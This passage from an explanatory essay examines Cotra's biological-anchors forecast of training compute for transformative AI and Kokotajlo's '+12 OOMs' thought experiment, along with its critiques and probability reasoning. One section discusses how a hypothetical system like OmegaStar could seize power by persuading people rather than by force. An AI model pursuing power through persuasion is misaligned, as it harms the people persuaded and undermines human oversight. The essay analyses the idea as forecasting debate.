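# Using compute-scaling scenarios to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs

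## Training compute and the threshold for transformative AI

Compute-scaling scenarios are thought experiments in which a forecaster supposes that AI developers have vastly more computing power than anyone owns, describes what they could build with it, and uses the result to estimate how much computation it would take to make an AI system with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which considers computers a trillion times faster than those of its day. Kokotajlo was responding to a forecast drafted in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The dispute that followed uses her framework, so this section explains the framework and its units first.

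### Counting compute

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. The network receives an example, makes a guess, and adjusts its parameters slightly so that it does better on similar examples. This process is all arithmetic, and each step, such as one addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produces a system, while FLOP/s is the number of operations hardware performs per second.

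GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. El Capitan, which the blog post *the singularity* (2025) gives as the fastest machine on the June 2025 list of supercomputers, performs 1.742 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so at full speed it could complete either run in about 16 hours. During training, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, and GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person around 3,000 years to read.

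An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so "+12 OOMs" on top of 10^23 FLOP means a trillion times as much compute, or 10^35 FLOP. The supercomputer El Capitan would need nearly two billion years to perform that many operations. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra thought slightly optimistic for 2020, it would cost a million trillion dollars. Lohn and Musser report in *AI and Compute* that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that first made deep learning popular, an increase of a little under six OOMs. An increase of twelve OOMs would require slightly more than two rounds of that growth.

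Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky proposed a definition along these lines in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares it with three rival definitions and treats all four as somewhat ambiguous. Cotra quantified the idea as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. She pictured a model doing this either by replacing human workers across a wide range of jobs or by automating the hardest parts of science and engineering, which would bring forward other technologies. The definition depends on a system's effect on the world, so a program that beats every human at chess but changes little else would not qualify.

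### The threshold

Let T be the smallest amount of training compute that would produce transformative AI with the methods of 2020, counted in orders of magnitude above 10^23 FLOP. If T is 3, a training run a thousand times larger than GPT-3's would have been enough, and if T is 12, the run would have had to be a trillion times larger.

Nobody knows T, so a forecaster can only hold a probability distribution over it. The convenient way to write this down is cumulatively:

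F(x) = the probability that T ≤ x

F(x) is the chance that x OOMs or fewer are enough. If someone thinks 10^35 FLOP has a 50% chance of being enough, their F(12) is 0.5. Subtraction gives the probability of a range, so F(12) − F(6) is the chance that the threshold lies above 10^29 FLOP and no higher than 10^35.

The threshold T must be tied to a particular year's methods because better methods lower it. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, cites a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms after 2012, which means that the compute needed for the same performance fell by more than one and a half OOMs. An undated threshold would fall in the same way, and two forecasters could quote different values of F(6) only because they had different years' methods in mind. Cotra therefore fixed the methods at 2020 and handled later improvement as a separate trend.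 Open Philanthropy's subsequent report on the speed of AI progress uses the same convention, considering what would have sufficed "using ideas and algorithms from 2020". Cotra gives the researchers of 2020 roughly two to five years to design a training run around the compute, so the convention allows for ordinary engineering but not for a further decade of discoveries.

F never falls as x rises. A developer with 10^30 FLOP can always use only 10^28, so whenever the smaller budget is enough, the larger one is too. This assumes that each budget is used as well as possible, since a badly designed run of 10^30 FLOP may well fail where a clever run of 10^28 succeeds. F also doesn't have to reach 1, because it is possible that no amount of compute would have produced TAI with the methods of 2020.

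### Cotra's framework

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. It combines a distribution over T, the compute that training run would take with 2020 methods, with three trends. According to Epoch AI's summary, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, which lowers the compute requirement; the price of computation halves about every two and a half years; and spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. TAI becomes affordable when a developer can buy as much compute as the training run requires.

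The trends had data behind them. T did not, and Cotra turned to biology for reference points, on the grounds that the human brain is the one working example of general intelligence. She built six estimates, the "biological anchors". Three of them, the neural network anchors, share a single calculation:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

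A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and added one order of magnitude to estimate that the model would need about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second to run. She inferred some 3 × 10^14 parameters from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, then used the parameter count to estimate how many pieces of experience the model must learn from. The remaining factor is the *effective horizon*, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning an unfamiliar profession.

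Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short (centred on 32 seconds), medium (about 9 hours) and long (about a year). With the medium horizon, each piece of experience takes around 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP corresponds to about 10^14 pieces. The difference in horizon accounts for almost all of the gap of seven orders of magnitude between the short and long medians.

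The genome anchor still assumes a model that takes about as much compute to run as a brain and has horizons of years, but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Instead of a model, the lifetime anchor starts from the computation that a brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

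| Anchor | Median, 2020 methods (FLOP) | OOMs above 10^23 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 8 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10.5 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 11.5 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 18 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none | none | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the true requirement is close to that anchor's estimate. She regarded the long horizon as the naive default, because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. But she gave more weight to the medium horizon, since researchers can train on human feedback instead of waiting for distant results, and a long task may break down into short steps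 of reasoning. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers she spoke to found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would take most of the compute. In the remaining 10%, even as much compute as evolution used would not be enough, and her model assumes no TAI this century.

Kokotajlo reads the overall median of Cotra's distribution as near 10^35 FLOP. A rough check using the table gives a similar figure. The weights on the three anchors that require the least compute, plus half of the medium-horizon weight, add up to 50%, which puts the median at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The check is only rough because each anchor is a distribution many OOMs wide, and these distributions overlap. In the notation above, Cotra's F(12) was about 0.5.

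Cotra's central forecast was a 50% chance of TAI by about 2050. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the AI boom but judges that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Even in 2020 the dates depended heavily on the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's own probabilities of TAI by 2036 as 2% on her conservative settings, 45% on her aggressive ones, and 18% as a best guess. Kokotajlo considered the distribution over T the most influential input. He calculated that raising F(12) from 50% to 80%, with everything else unchanged, would make the median about ten years earlier.

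### Enough and not enough

Two kinds of evidence constrain the threshold T, one from above and one from below. For example, if a drug trial shows that 800 milligrams of a new antibiotic clears an infection, the smallest effective dose is at most 800 milligrams, but it could be 790 or 8. If the trial instead shows only that 50 milligrams does nothing, the smallest effective dose, if there is one, is more than 50 milligrams, and 800 may or may not work.

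Like the successful 800-milligram trial, evidence of sufficiency indicates that some level X is enough (T ≤ X) and raises F(X) towards 1. Like the failed trial, evidence of insufficiency indicates that some level x is not enough (T > x) and lowers F(x) towards 0. Neither implies the other. For example, a forecaster can be certain that 10^35 FLOP would be enough and still have no proof that 10^34, or even 10^25, would be too little.

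It is also easier to show that an amount of compute is sufficient than to show that it is insufficient. T is a minimum over every possible way of spending the compute, so one workable design is enough to show sufficiency, while showing insufficiency requires that every design at that level fail. GPT-3 did not transform the economy, but strictly speaking, that shows only that one use of 10^23 FLOP was not transformative.

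Cotra used an argument about markets to discount low thresholds. AlphaStar cost around a million dollars to train, and many companies could have paid far more. If a run of that size, or one a few orders of magnitude larger, could have produced a transformative model, she would have expected some firm to have trained one already, or at least to have trained models with a massive economic impact. She therefore set the probability of a threshold below 10^23 FLOP to about zero, left the probabilities above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and applied a sliding discount in between. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors. The inference is reasonable but indirect. It assumes that firms would have recognised the opportunity, and it gives no reason to discount thresholds above 10^27 FLOP, four orders of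 magnitude above the largest runs at the time.

At the upper end, Cotra relied on estimates of how much compute would be enough. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute would work, and 90% likely once the evolution anchor was included. Between 10^27 and 10^38 FLOP, a range of roughly eleven OOMs, her weights rested mostly on judgement. She said that intuitive priors, which differ from person to person, matter more for dividing weight among the anchors than for judging whether the evolution anchor's compute would suffice. Kokotajlo's scenario addresses the upper part of that range. His five designs for using 10^35 FLOP are meant to provide evidence that x = 12 is enough, but by themselves they don't show how far below 12 the threshold lies.

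## The thought experiment of a trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* on the forum LessWrong on 1 March 2021. He had read Cotra's report many times and kept notes of his disagreements with it. He wrote only about the disagreement that most affected her dates, which was whether developers could get TAI by using far more compute, without new ideas.

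### The premise and the two questions

In the story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom still happens. Over the next five years, DeepMind spends 10^35 FLOP on a project in place of AlphaStar, which really used 10^23, and OpenAI does the same in place of GPT-3. An ordinary academic project that would have used 10^20 FLOP uses 10^32, a billion times what GPT-3 used. Kokotajlo asks readers to ignore side effects, such as researchers taking AI safety more seriously or concluding from the fairy's visit that they live in a simulation.

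He first asks what AI projects could build in this world, and suggests that readers spend five minutes on their own answers before looking at his. He then asks how likely TAI is to appear by the end of 2020. He thinks unlimited compute would obviously be enough, since neural networks can in principle approximate any function and a developer could keep searching until they found a network that worked. The question therefore needs a limit to be useful, and he chose 10^35 FLOP, roughly Cotra's median.

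The second question is meant as a concrete way of asking for F(12), the probability that T is at most 12, though the two don't match exactly. F(12) concerns one training run with the methods of 2020, whereas the fairy's world has several companies with 10^35 FLOP each, many smaller projects, and five years in which to learn from failures. One commenter suggested that researchers there would do better to search for new learning algorithms than to enlarge their existing networks. Any algorithms they found would help bring about TAI in the story, but nobody knew those algorithms in the real 2020. A careful reader might therefore answer the second question with a slightly higher probability than F(12).

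Kokotajlo's answer is 90%. He says his own view of the designs would put it at 99%, because he couldn't think of a plausible way for all of them to fail. He subtracted nine points to account for possibilities he might have missed and the judgment of people who disagreed with him.

To show how such an answer changes a forecast, Kokotajlo uses the more modest figure of 80%. He multiplies every probability in Cotra's distribution below 10^35 FLOP by 1.6, which keeps its shape but raises the total from 50% to 80%. The new median is the compute level at which Cotra's original cumulative probability was about 31%, because 0.31 × 1.6 is about 0.5. On her trends, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together add about 2.4 OOMs a decade, and growth in spending adds at most 1.5 more until spending reaches its ceiling. Kokotajlo's shift of about ten years, from around 2050 to around 2040, therefore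 corresponds to a median requirement about two to four OOMs lower.

His reviewers disputed the assumption that the extra probability spreads over the lower levels in this way. But the dispute matters only to someone who accepts a high probability at 12 OOMs, and he uses the five designs to argue for that.

### Five ways to spend 10^35 FLOP

**OmegaStar** is AlphaStar with 10^7 times as many parameters, or about as many as a human brain has synapses. AlphaStar itself has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. The larger network needs 10^7 times as much computation for each move, so the same amount of StarCraft practice would take 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo treats this as a ceiling, since larger networks seem to need less practice to reach a given skill level. He then gives OmegaStar as much practice on each of the 30,000 games in the library of Steam, an online game store.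 That comes to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a little under a third of the budget, though he rounds it down to a tenth.

With the remainder, OmegaStar reads the entire internet and learns to predict missing words, missing pieces of images and later parts of videos. It also talks to billions of people through a chat interface and tries to keep them engaged. This training could lead to TAI through transfer learning, in which practice on one task improves performance on another. Kokotajlo claims only that a network that has to master 30,000 games might learn general skills that work across many of them, instead of 30,000 separate sets of tricks, and that these skills might also be useful outside games.

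**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model, GPT-7, which has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points of text, audio and video. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per data point, so the run uses about 6 × 10^34 FLOP, which Kokotajlo rounds to 10^34. GPT-3's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was about half of GPT-1's. Kokotajlo expected GPT-7's loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's, based on the scaling trends of the time. The data could be harder to get than the compute, because the scenario supplies only compute and 10^17 data points is over 300,000 times as many as GPT-3 processed.

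The public then writes a library of prompts, each of which gets GPT-7 to do one job, such as breaking a vague question into precise ones, drawing up a plan or searching the web. The prompts work as functions, and larger functions call smaller ones. A fact-checking function, for example, might divide an article into paragraphs, pick out the factual claims, write a search query for each and compare the results with the claim. An article-writing function could then call the fact-checker. Kokotajlo calls such an arrangement a bureaucracy. The most elaborate kind would run continuously as an agent, taking in information, writing notes for its later use, and making and carrying out plans to achieve goals listed in a text file. In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he equates the bureaucracies in his early scenarios with what became known as agent scaffolding,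 the software around a language model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

The remaining compute goes on artificial evolution. Kokotajlo runs 50,000 different bureaucracies for 10^8 function calls each, or about three years at one call per second. He keeps the best performers, makes new variants of them, and repeats this for 50,000 generations:

10^8 calls × 50,000 bureaucracies × 50,000 generations × (6 × 10^17 FLOP per call) = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

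He rounds this to 10^35. A commenter pointed out that six FLOP per parameter is the figure for training, which includes working out how to adjust the parameters, and that running the model takes only two. With that correction, the search takes 5 × 10^34 FLOP, and the search and the training run together take 1.1 × 10^35, almost exactly the budget.

The same commenter noticed a more serious problem, which is that the sum counts only one token per call. A function that reads a paragraph and checks a claim would need many more. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search would need three OOMs more compute, or 1.5 × 10^38 FLOP on Kokotajlo's figures and 5 × 10^37 with the correction. The design would then be an argument about a threshold of nearly 15 OOMs, not 12. To get back to the original amount of compute, the developers could cut the search to about 1,600 bureaucracies and 1,600 generations. It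 is hard to say how much worse this smaller search would be, because Kokotajlo gives no reason for thinking that the search needs 50,000 of either.

**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story by Greg Egan, is for readers who suspect that human intelligence has some ingredient a scaled-up neural network would lack. The plan is to find that ingredient by rerunning evolution. Developers build a planet-sized virtual world with fairly realistic physics, fill it with simple creatures that have virtual genomes, and let them evolve for up to a billion simulated years. Cotra estimated evolution at 10^41 FLOP, so the simulation has to be a million times more efficient than nature.

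Kokotajlo suggests several ways to save compute:

- The simulation could begin with large-brained land animals, which he thinks might save one or two OOMs, because Cotra's estimate assumes that the average creature has a brain about the size of a nematode worm's.
- Large brains could cost the creatures little energy, and parents could pass on parts of their trained networks to their offspring.
- The developers could raise the mutation rate, stop wasteful contests such as the one that gives deer bigger and bigger antlers, and intervene when a species gets stuck.
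- They could select for intelligence directly, for instance by scattering monoliths that dispense food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles. Kokotajlo compares this with dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than natural selection changes wolves.

Only the first suggestion includes a number, and the others would have to supply four or five of the six OOMs. Cotra's figure also covers only the computation in animals' brains, so simulating the virtual planet would take additional compute. The million-fold saving is possible, since evolution was not selecting specifically for intelligence, but the list doesn't establish it. In a later exchange, Kokotajlo wondered how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce another species as intelligent as humans. He thought that an answer below a trillion would suggest that Crystal Nights could work if it started from something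 about as smart as a chimpanzee, which OmegaStar arguably would be. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on how much computation the brain performs, replied that the argument depended heavily on starting from something that smart.

**Skunkworks** applies the compute to engineering. An evolutionary search program had already designed antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft and, according to Kokotajlo, greatly outperformed the contractor's version. The program generated a design, simulated its performance, altered it and tried again. In Skunkworks, each simulation uses a million times more compute. The search tries 1,000 variations of each design for 1,000 generations, which adds another factor of a million and brings the total to twelve OOMs. A copy of OmegaStar might also help to choose the changes.

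Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this would be a big deal. He mentioned designing nanomachines, and the danger that small states and other groups could build weapons of mass destruction more easily. The second would be important, but it is not obviously a change like the industrial revolution. A commenter from the aerospace industry added that more compute would not solve many problems in that field. For example, engineers who want to know how propellant sloshes in zero gravity lack good experimental data, and a more detailed simulation doesn't supply it.

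**Neuromorph** simulates brains. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed set of equations for a neuron's electrical activity, takes 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron. Simulating a human brain, with about 10^11 neurons, therefore takes roughly 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a simulated year, which Kokotajlo rounds up to 10^25. Scanners can't record a living brain in enough detail to copy it, so the developers would scan someone as well as they could, fill in the gaps with random but biologically plausible values, and run the result for a year. Kokotajlo expects gibberish at first. The developers would then vary the rules and starting conditions over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each, which brings the total to 10^35 FLOP.

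He notes that children's brains also start with randomly connected neurons and still learn. But one-year-olds can't do research, so a selection process that stops after a year would have to pick out future scientists by how they behave as infants. Another commenter expected the plan to leave the developers with many open choices. Guessing would produce gibberish forever, and searching through all the combinations would soon use up their compute. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, though he still put its chances above 50%, without much confidence.

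### Whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough

The case that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI depends on what each design could be expected to do. Showing that the designs fit within that budget is not yet evidence that it is enough. Nobody has tried using 10^35 FLOP, so there is no result comparable to the successful antibiotic trial.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, reviewed *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* and praised it for asking what could be done with a given amount of compute. According to the review, forecasters tend to imagine a technology and ask how much compute it would take, which assumes that the technology is a sensible use of that much compute. If they start from the compute instead, they are more likely to notice an easier way to get the same result, or a better result from the same amount of compute. But nostalgebraist found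 the five designs much less convincing, because they describe how the compute would be used and not what it would achieve. Skunkworks, for instance, puts six OOMs into simulation and six into search, and readers have to infer for themselves that the result would be amazing.

Amp has the same gap, since it doesn't relate the size of the search to the ability of the resulting agent. As nostalgebraist pointed out, developers could already have tried a smaller version with GPT-3, using 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run. On Kokotajlo's assumption of one token per call, this would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took to train. Anyone who thinks 1,600 generations are too few should be able to explain what they are too few for, and why 50,000 would be enough. Without a relationship between search size and ability, we can't judge whether either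 number is large enough.

Kokotajlo agreed that he could have done much more to argue that the designs would be transformative. He had left the arguments out partly to save space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing sketches of powerful AI systems, and he had hoped that readers would raise objections to particular designs. When he later outlined the argument, he extrapolated measured performance trends to systems the size of OmegaStar and GPT-7. He also expected that abilities that had appeared as models grew, such as transfer learning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples), would strengthen and that new ones would appear. He admitted that he had not spelled this argument out anywhere, even to his own satisfaction, and that he might be overrating it.

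This is a reasonable argument that GPT-7 would be extremely capable, but it doesn't show that GPT-7 would be transformative. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and no one had plotted it against economic growth. A model with a quarter of GPT-3's loss might be able to run a laboratory, or it might only be able to imitate laboratory reports perfectly. Carlsmith agreed with Kokotajlo that the trends would probably continue for at least the next few OOMs, but he thought it mattered more whether better scores would mean systems that could plan and act strategically in the world. He gave a 65% probability that 12 OOMs would be enough for such systems.

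A more specific objection to OmegaStar is that its games take thousands of actions to win, while seizing power in the real world might require planning over billions and would involve far more sensory information at each step. If training compute rises in proportion to the number of actions, this increase adds six orders of magnitude, bringing the game training alone to about 10^40 FLOP. The objection uses Cotra's concept of effective horizon and leads to something like her higher estimates.

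Kokotajlo replied that training a system on many short games would get it a long way towards planning over long periods without needing the full amount of compute. He also thought that it wouldn't need to control robots, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do, and that this would take fewer actions than a military conquest. The first reply is directly relevant to T, but it is a conjecture about transfer learning. The other two are about seizing power, so they are weaker evidence that OmegaStar would be transformative in Cotra's sense. An AI that is very persuasive but can't do research or engineering might be extremely dangerous and still not raise economic growth tenfold. The objector thought that Kokotajlo had made a strong case for "something crazy happening by 2030" and a weaker one for an AI takeover by then.

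Kokotajlo also looked for ways in which 12 OOMs might not be enough. In the original post, he could think of only one, which was that TAI might require some special mental structure that even Crystal Nights could not find. The poll he attached suggested that almost everyone would answer 80% or more, but he then talked to several people who would not, and posted a revised view. The first possibility he raised there was that the scaling laws might break. Language models had followed a steady line over about five OOMs, but that did not guarantee another five, and the LSTM, an earlier type of network, had arguably levelled off. He thought there was about a 20% chance that the scaling laws would break within the next six OOMs. If they did, he thought Amp would have perhaps an 80% chance of failing and OmegaStar would probably fail too, but he did not think the other three designs would suffer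 in the same way.

### Combining several routes

That last point matters because not all the designs have to work. Each is a route, one particular way of turning compute into TAI, and each has its own threshold. The overall threshold is the smallest of them:

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅, …)

If OmegaStar needs 15 OOMs, Crystal Nights needs 18 and Amp needs 11, then T is at most 11, even though the other two routes would fail at 12. The probability that T is at most 12 is therefore one minus the probability that every route fails at 12.

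Suppose each of the five designs has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. The probability that all five fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the probability that at least one works is about 97%. Someone could therefore be quite sceptical of every design and still give a higher probability than Kokotajlo's 90%.

However, the routes are not independent. They might share a flaw, such as being unable to find an essential ingredient of intelligence. If the flaw exists, every route fails, and if it doesn't, the routes succeed or fail independently. The table varies the probability of the flaw while keeping each route's overall chance of success at 50%.

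| Probability of a shared flaw | Each route's chance if there is no flaw | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 56% | 88% |
| 20% | 63% | 79% |
| 30% | 71% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the five routes amount to one, since they all work or all fail together. The other rows show how quickly the number of routes stops mattering. With a 20% chance of a shared flaw, increasing the number of routes from five to fifty would raise the total only from 79% to 80%. In this example, the total can reach 90% only if the probability of a shared flaw is about 8% or less. A reader deciding whether to believe 90% would therefore learn more from looking for flaws the designs might share than from estimating each design's chances.

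OmegaStar and Amp both depend on neural networks continuing to improve as they grow, and Skunkworks may borrow OmegaStar. Amp, Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph all try many variants and keep the best, which works only if the developers have an easy and reliable way to test which is best. It is easy to check how well a simulated antenna transmits, but much harder to check whether one bureaucracy would run a research programme better than another. All five also have to change the world outside the computer, where factories, experiments and regulators would be no faster than before.

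Some of the designs could work even if others fail. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph don't rely on the scaling laws, so they might still work if those laws break. But Kokotajlo later accepted that Skunkworks and Neuromorph were less plausible than the rest and added only a little to the total. Most of his 90% therefore comes from OmegaStar, Amp and Crystal Nights. OmegaStar and Amp share their main weakness, and Crystal Nights needs a million-fold reduction in compute that no one has shown to be possible.

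### What the detail adds

Kokotajlo described specific designs, although he could have asked for F(12) without them. In an interview with Asterisk, he argues that people who discuss the future of AI in abstractions, such as "fast versus slow takeoff", often talk past each other, and that telling concrete stories would clear up some of the confusion. Writing a story down also exposes its plot holes, as the comments on his 2021 post show. A reader who had the number of calls, bureaucracies and generations could find the missing factor of 1,000 in a few minutes, which would have been impossible if the post had said only "we could search over arrangements of language models".

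The disadvantage is that detail can make a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a woman named Linda who had been a politically active philosophy student. Most people rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high.

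Amp is also a conjunction of four steps. GPT-7 has to train successfully, the functions have to work together, the evolutionary search has to find good agents, and the agents have to transform the economy. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed would be only 41%. But Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine the best version of each design, built by experts who would fix what didn't work. On that reading, Amp stands for a whole family of systems that use large language models as components, and it is more likely that some system in the family works than that the exact plan does. The fallacy would be to assign the family's probability to the plan, or to consider the family more probable because the plan is vivid.

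A related effect applies to the list of five as a whole. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support theory*, asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked other students about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Breaking a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, makes it seem more likely. Kokotajlo unpacks success into five designs but leaves failure undivided, which probably raises readers' answers by itself. Some increase is still reasonable, because a reader who had never thought of simulating a brain has learned of another route and should raise their estimate a little. But a fair test would describe five ways of failing in the same detail before asking for a number.

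It would also help with failures nobody has thought of. In *Fault trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. When the researchers left out several major causes, people should have moved all of that probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics did little better. Kokotajlo's 99% rested on his being unable to describe a plausible way for every design to fail, which is the kind of evidence that people in this experiment overrated. He was right to lower his estimate, though nothing in his post shows whether nine points was enough.

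## Does enough at a high level make a lower level more likely?

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the probabilities given to much smaller amounts of compute than his designs use. When he raised F(12) from 50% to 80%, he multiplied every probability below 12 OOMs by 1.6. A reader who had given 6 OOMs a 15% chance of being enough would now give it 24%, although none of the five designs runs on 6 OOMs. In 2021, people debated at length whether such designs provide any evidence about 6 OOMs, beneath a review of the post that Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret wrote for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

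### A misreading about dates

The reviewers found the designs worrying and broadly agreed that a reader should move some probability from above 12 OOMs to nearer 12. Their main objection was that the designs give a reason to expect TAI soon only if developers can soon get 12 OOMs more compute, with memory and bandwidth (the rate at which a machine moves data) to match. They took the post to assume this.

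The reviewers found no defence of this assumption in the post, and they doubted it partly because bandwidth grows far more slowly than computing speed. Also, in their quick look at Cotra's report, almost all the forecast improvement in hardware came from technologies that did not yet work or that nobody could yet scale up. The argument was supposed to work without new ideas in software, but it seemed to need several breakthroughs in hardware. The reviewers thought the post might even lead some people to expect TAI later, if the most convincing plans for it need more compute than anyone will have for a long time.

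Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. He expected developers to get nowhere near 12 OOMs soon. But he thought they might cross about 6 OOMs in the short term, and in Cotra's framework the chance of TAI in that period depends on F(6), so the 12-OOM scenario matters only for what it implies about F(6).

His shorter forecast follows if the distribution keeps Cotra's shape up to 12 OOMs while the total probability in that range rises. He noted that someone could instead put all the extra probability between 9 and 12 OOMs, in which case a high F(12) would not make TAI any more likely in the near future.

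One of the reviewers accepted that they had misread Kokotajlo, who had written that the bulk of the probability should lie *by* the 10^35 mark, not *at* it. But the reviewer thought that the original problem remained in a different form. Kokotajlo no longer had to show that 12 OOMs would arrive soon, but he did have to show why examples at 12 OOMs should change anyone's mind about 6 OOMs.

### Dollars and bridges

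The reviewer compared this to a plan for making a product with 10^12 dollars. If the plan would also work with 10^6 dollars, its author should have described the cheaper version. If it wouldn't, it is no evidence that anyone could make the product for 10^6 dollars. On this view, the five designs justify putting more probability on 12 OOMs or just below, but don't justify changing the probability at 6.

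The analogy is a fair warning, but it is incomplete. Whoever wrote the expensive plan may not know the cheapest method, and T depends on the cheapest method. Suppose also that we had given a 50% chance to the product being impossible at any price. A sound plan for making it with 10^12 dollars rules that out, so we have to reassign the 50%, and the analogy doesn't explain why none of it should go to the cheaper versions.

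Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that a bridge is being built near his hometown and wonder how much steel it will take. You know little about bridges, so you consider anything from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, so the local bridge will almost certainly take less. Kokotajlo says you should spread the probability you had given to the higher figures over all the remaining ones, not just 10^4 and 10^5 tons. This makes 10^2 and 10^3 tons more likely too.

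If you began with equal probability on each of the eight powers of ten, each had 12.5%. The record bridge rules out the four powers from 10^6 tons up, so the other four rise to 25% each. The chance that the bridge needs only 10^2 or 10^3 tons doubles from 25% to 50%, even though you haven't looked up any small bridges.

This procedure is called renormalising. You remove the probability on values the evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by the same factor until the total is 100% again. If the evidence only makes the high values unlikely, you reduce their probability instead of removing it, and still scale up the rest by a common factor, as Kokotajlo did when he multiplied by 1.6.

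The bridge example makes renormalising look a little more obvious than it is. We already know that an ordinary bridge takes much less steel than the longest one in the world, and that knowledge alone favours the low figures. We have no comparable knowledge about TAI, so 10^35 FLOP could be far more compute than it needs or about the right amount.

The reviewer agreed that an update on the bridge would work as Kokotajlo described, but proposed a different picture for AI, in which there are several ways of reaching TAI, each with some chance of coming first and its own distribution over dates. One of them is "prosaic" AI, which developers would build by scaling up existing methods. A sceptic might read Kokotajlo's post and expect prosaic AI sooner without thinking it any more likely to come first. For example, if the sceptic gives it a 10% chance of coming first, and the chance of an early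 arrival in that case rises from 15% to 24%, the overall chance of TAI arriving early rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

That is a sensible way to forecast dates, but it doesn't help much in estimating T. The definition of T fixes the methods at those of 2020, so an approach that nobody had invented by then can't affect F(6), even if it would produce transformative AI first. The reviewer's objection is stronger if we apply it to the methods of 2020. There may be several approaches among those too, and evidence that one would work may have no bearing on whether another would. Another commenter developed this objection.

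### Where renormalising fails

The commenter described a game with two fair coins, x and y. If x lands heads, you score 1, however y lands. If x lands tails, you score 2 when y is heads and 3 when y is tails. Before you look at either coin, you have a 50% chance of scoring 1, a 25% chance of scoring 2 and a 25% chance of scoring 3.

Now you look at y and see heads, so a score of 3 is impossible. x is still a fair coin that you haven't looked at, so the chance of a score of 1 is still 50%, and all of the probability that was on 3 should go to 2. Renormalising would wrongly give a 67% chance of a score of 1 and a 33% chance of a score of 2.

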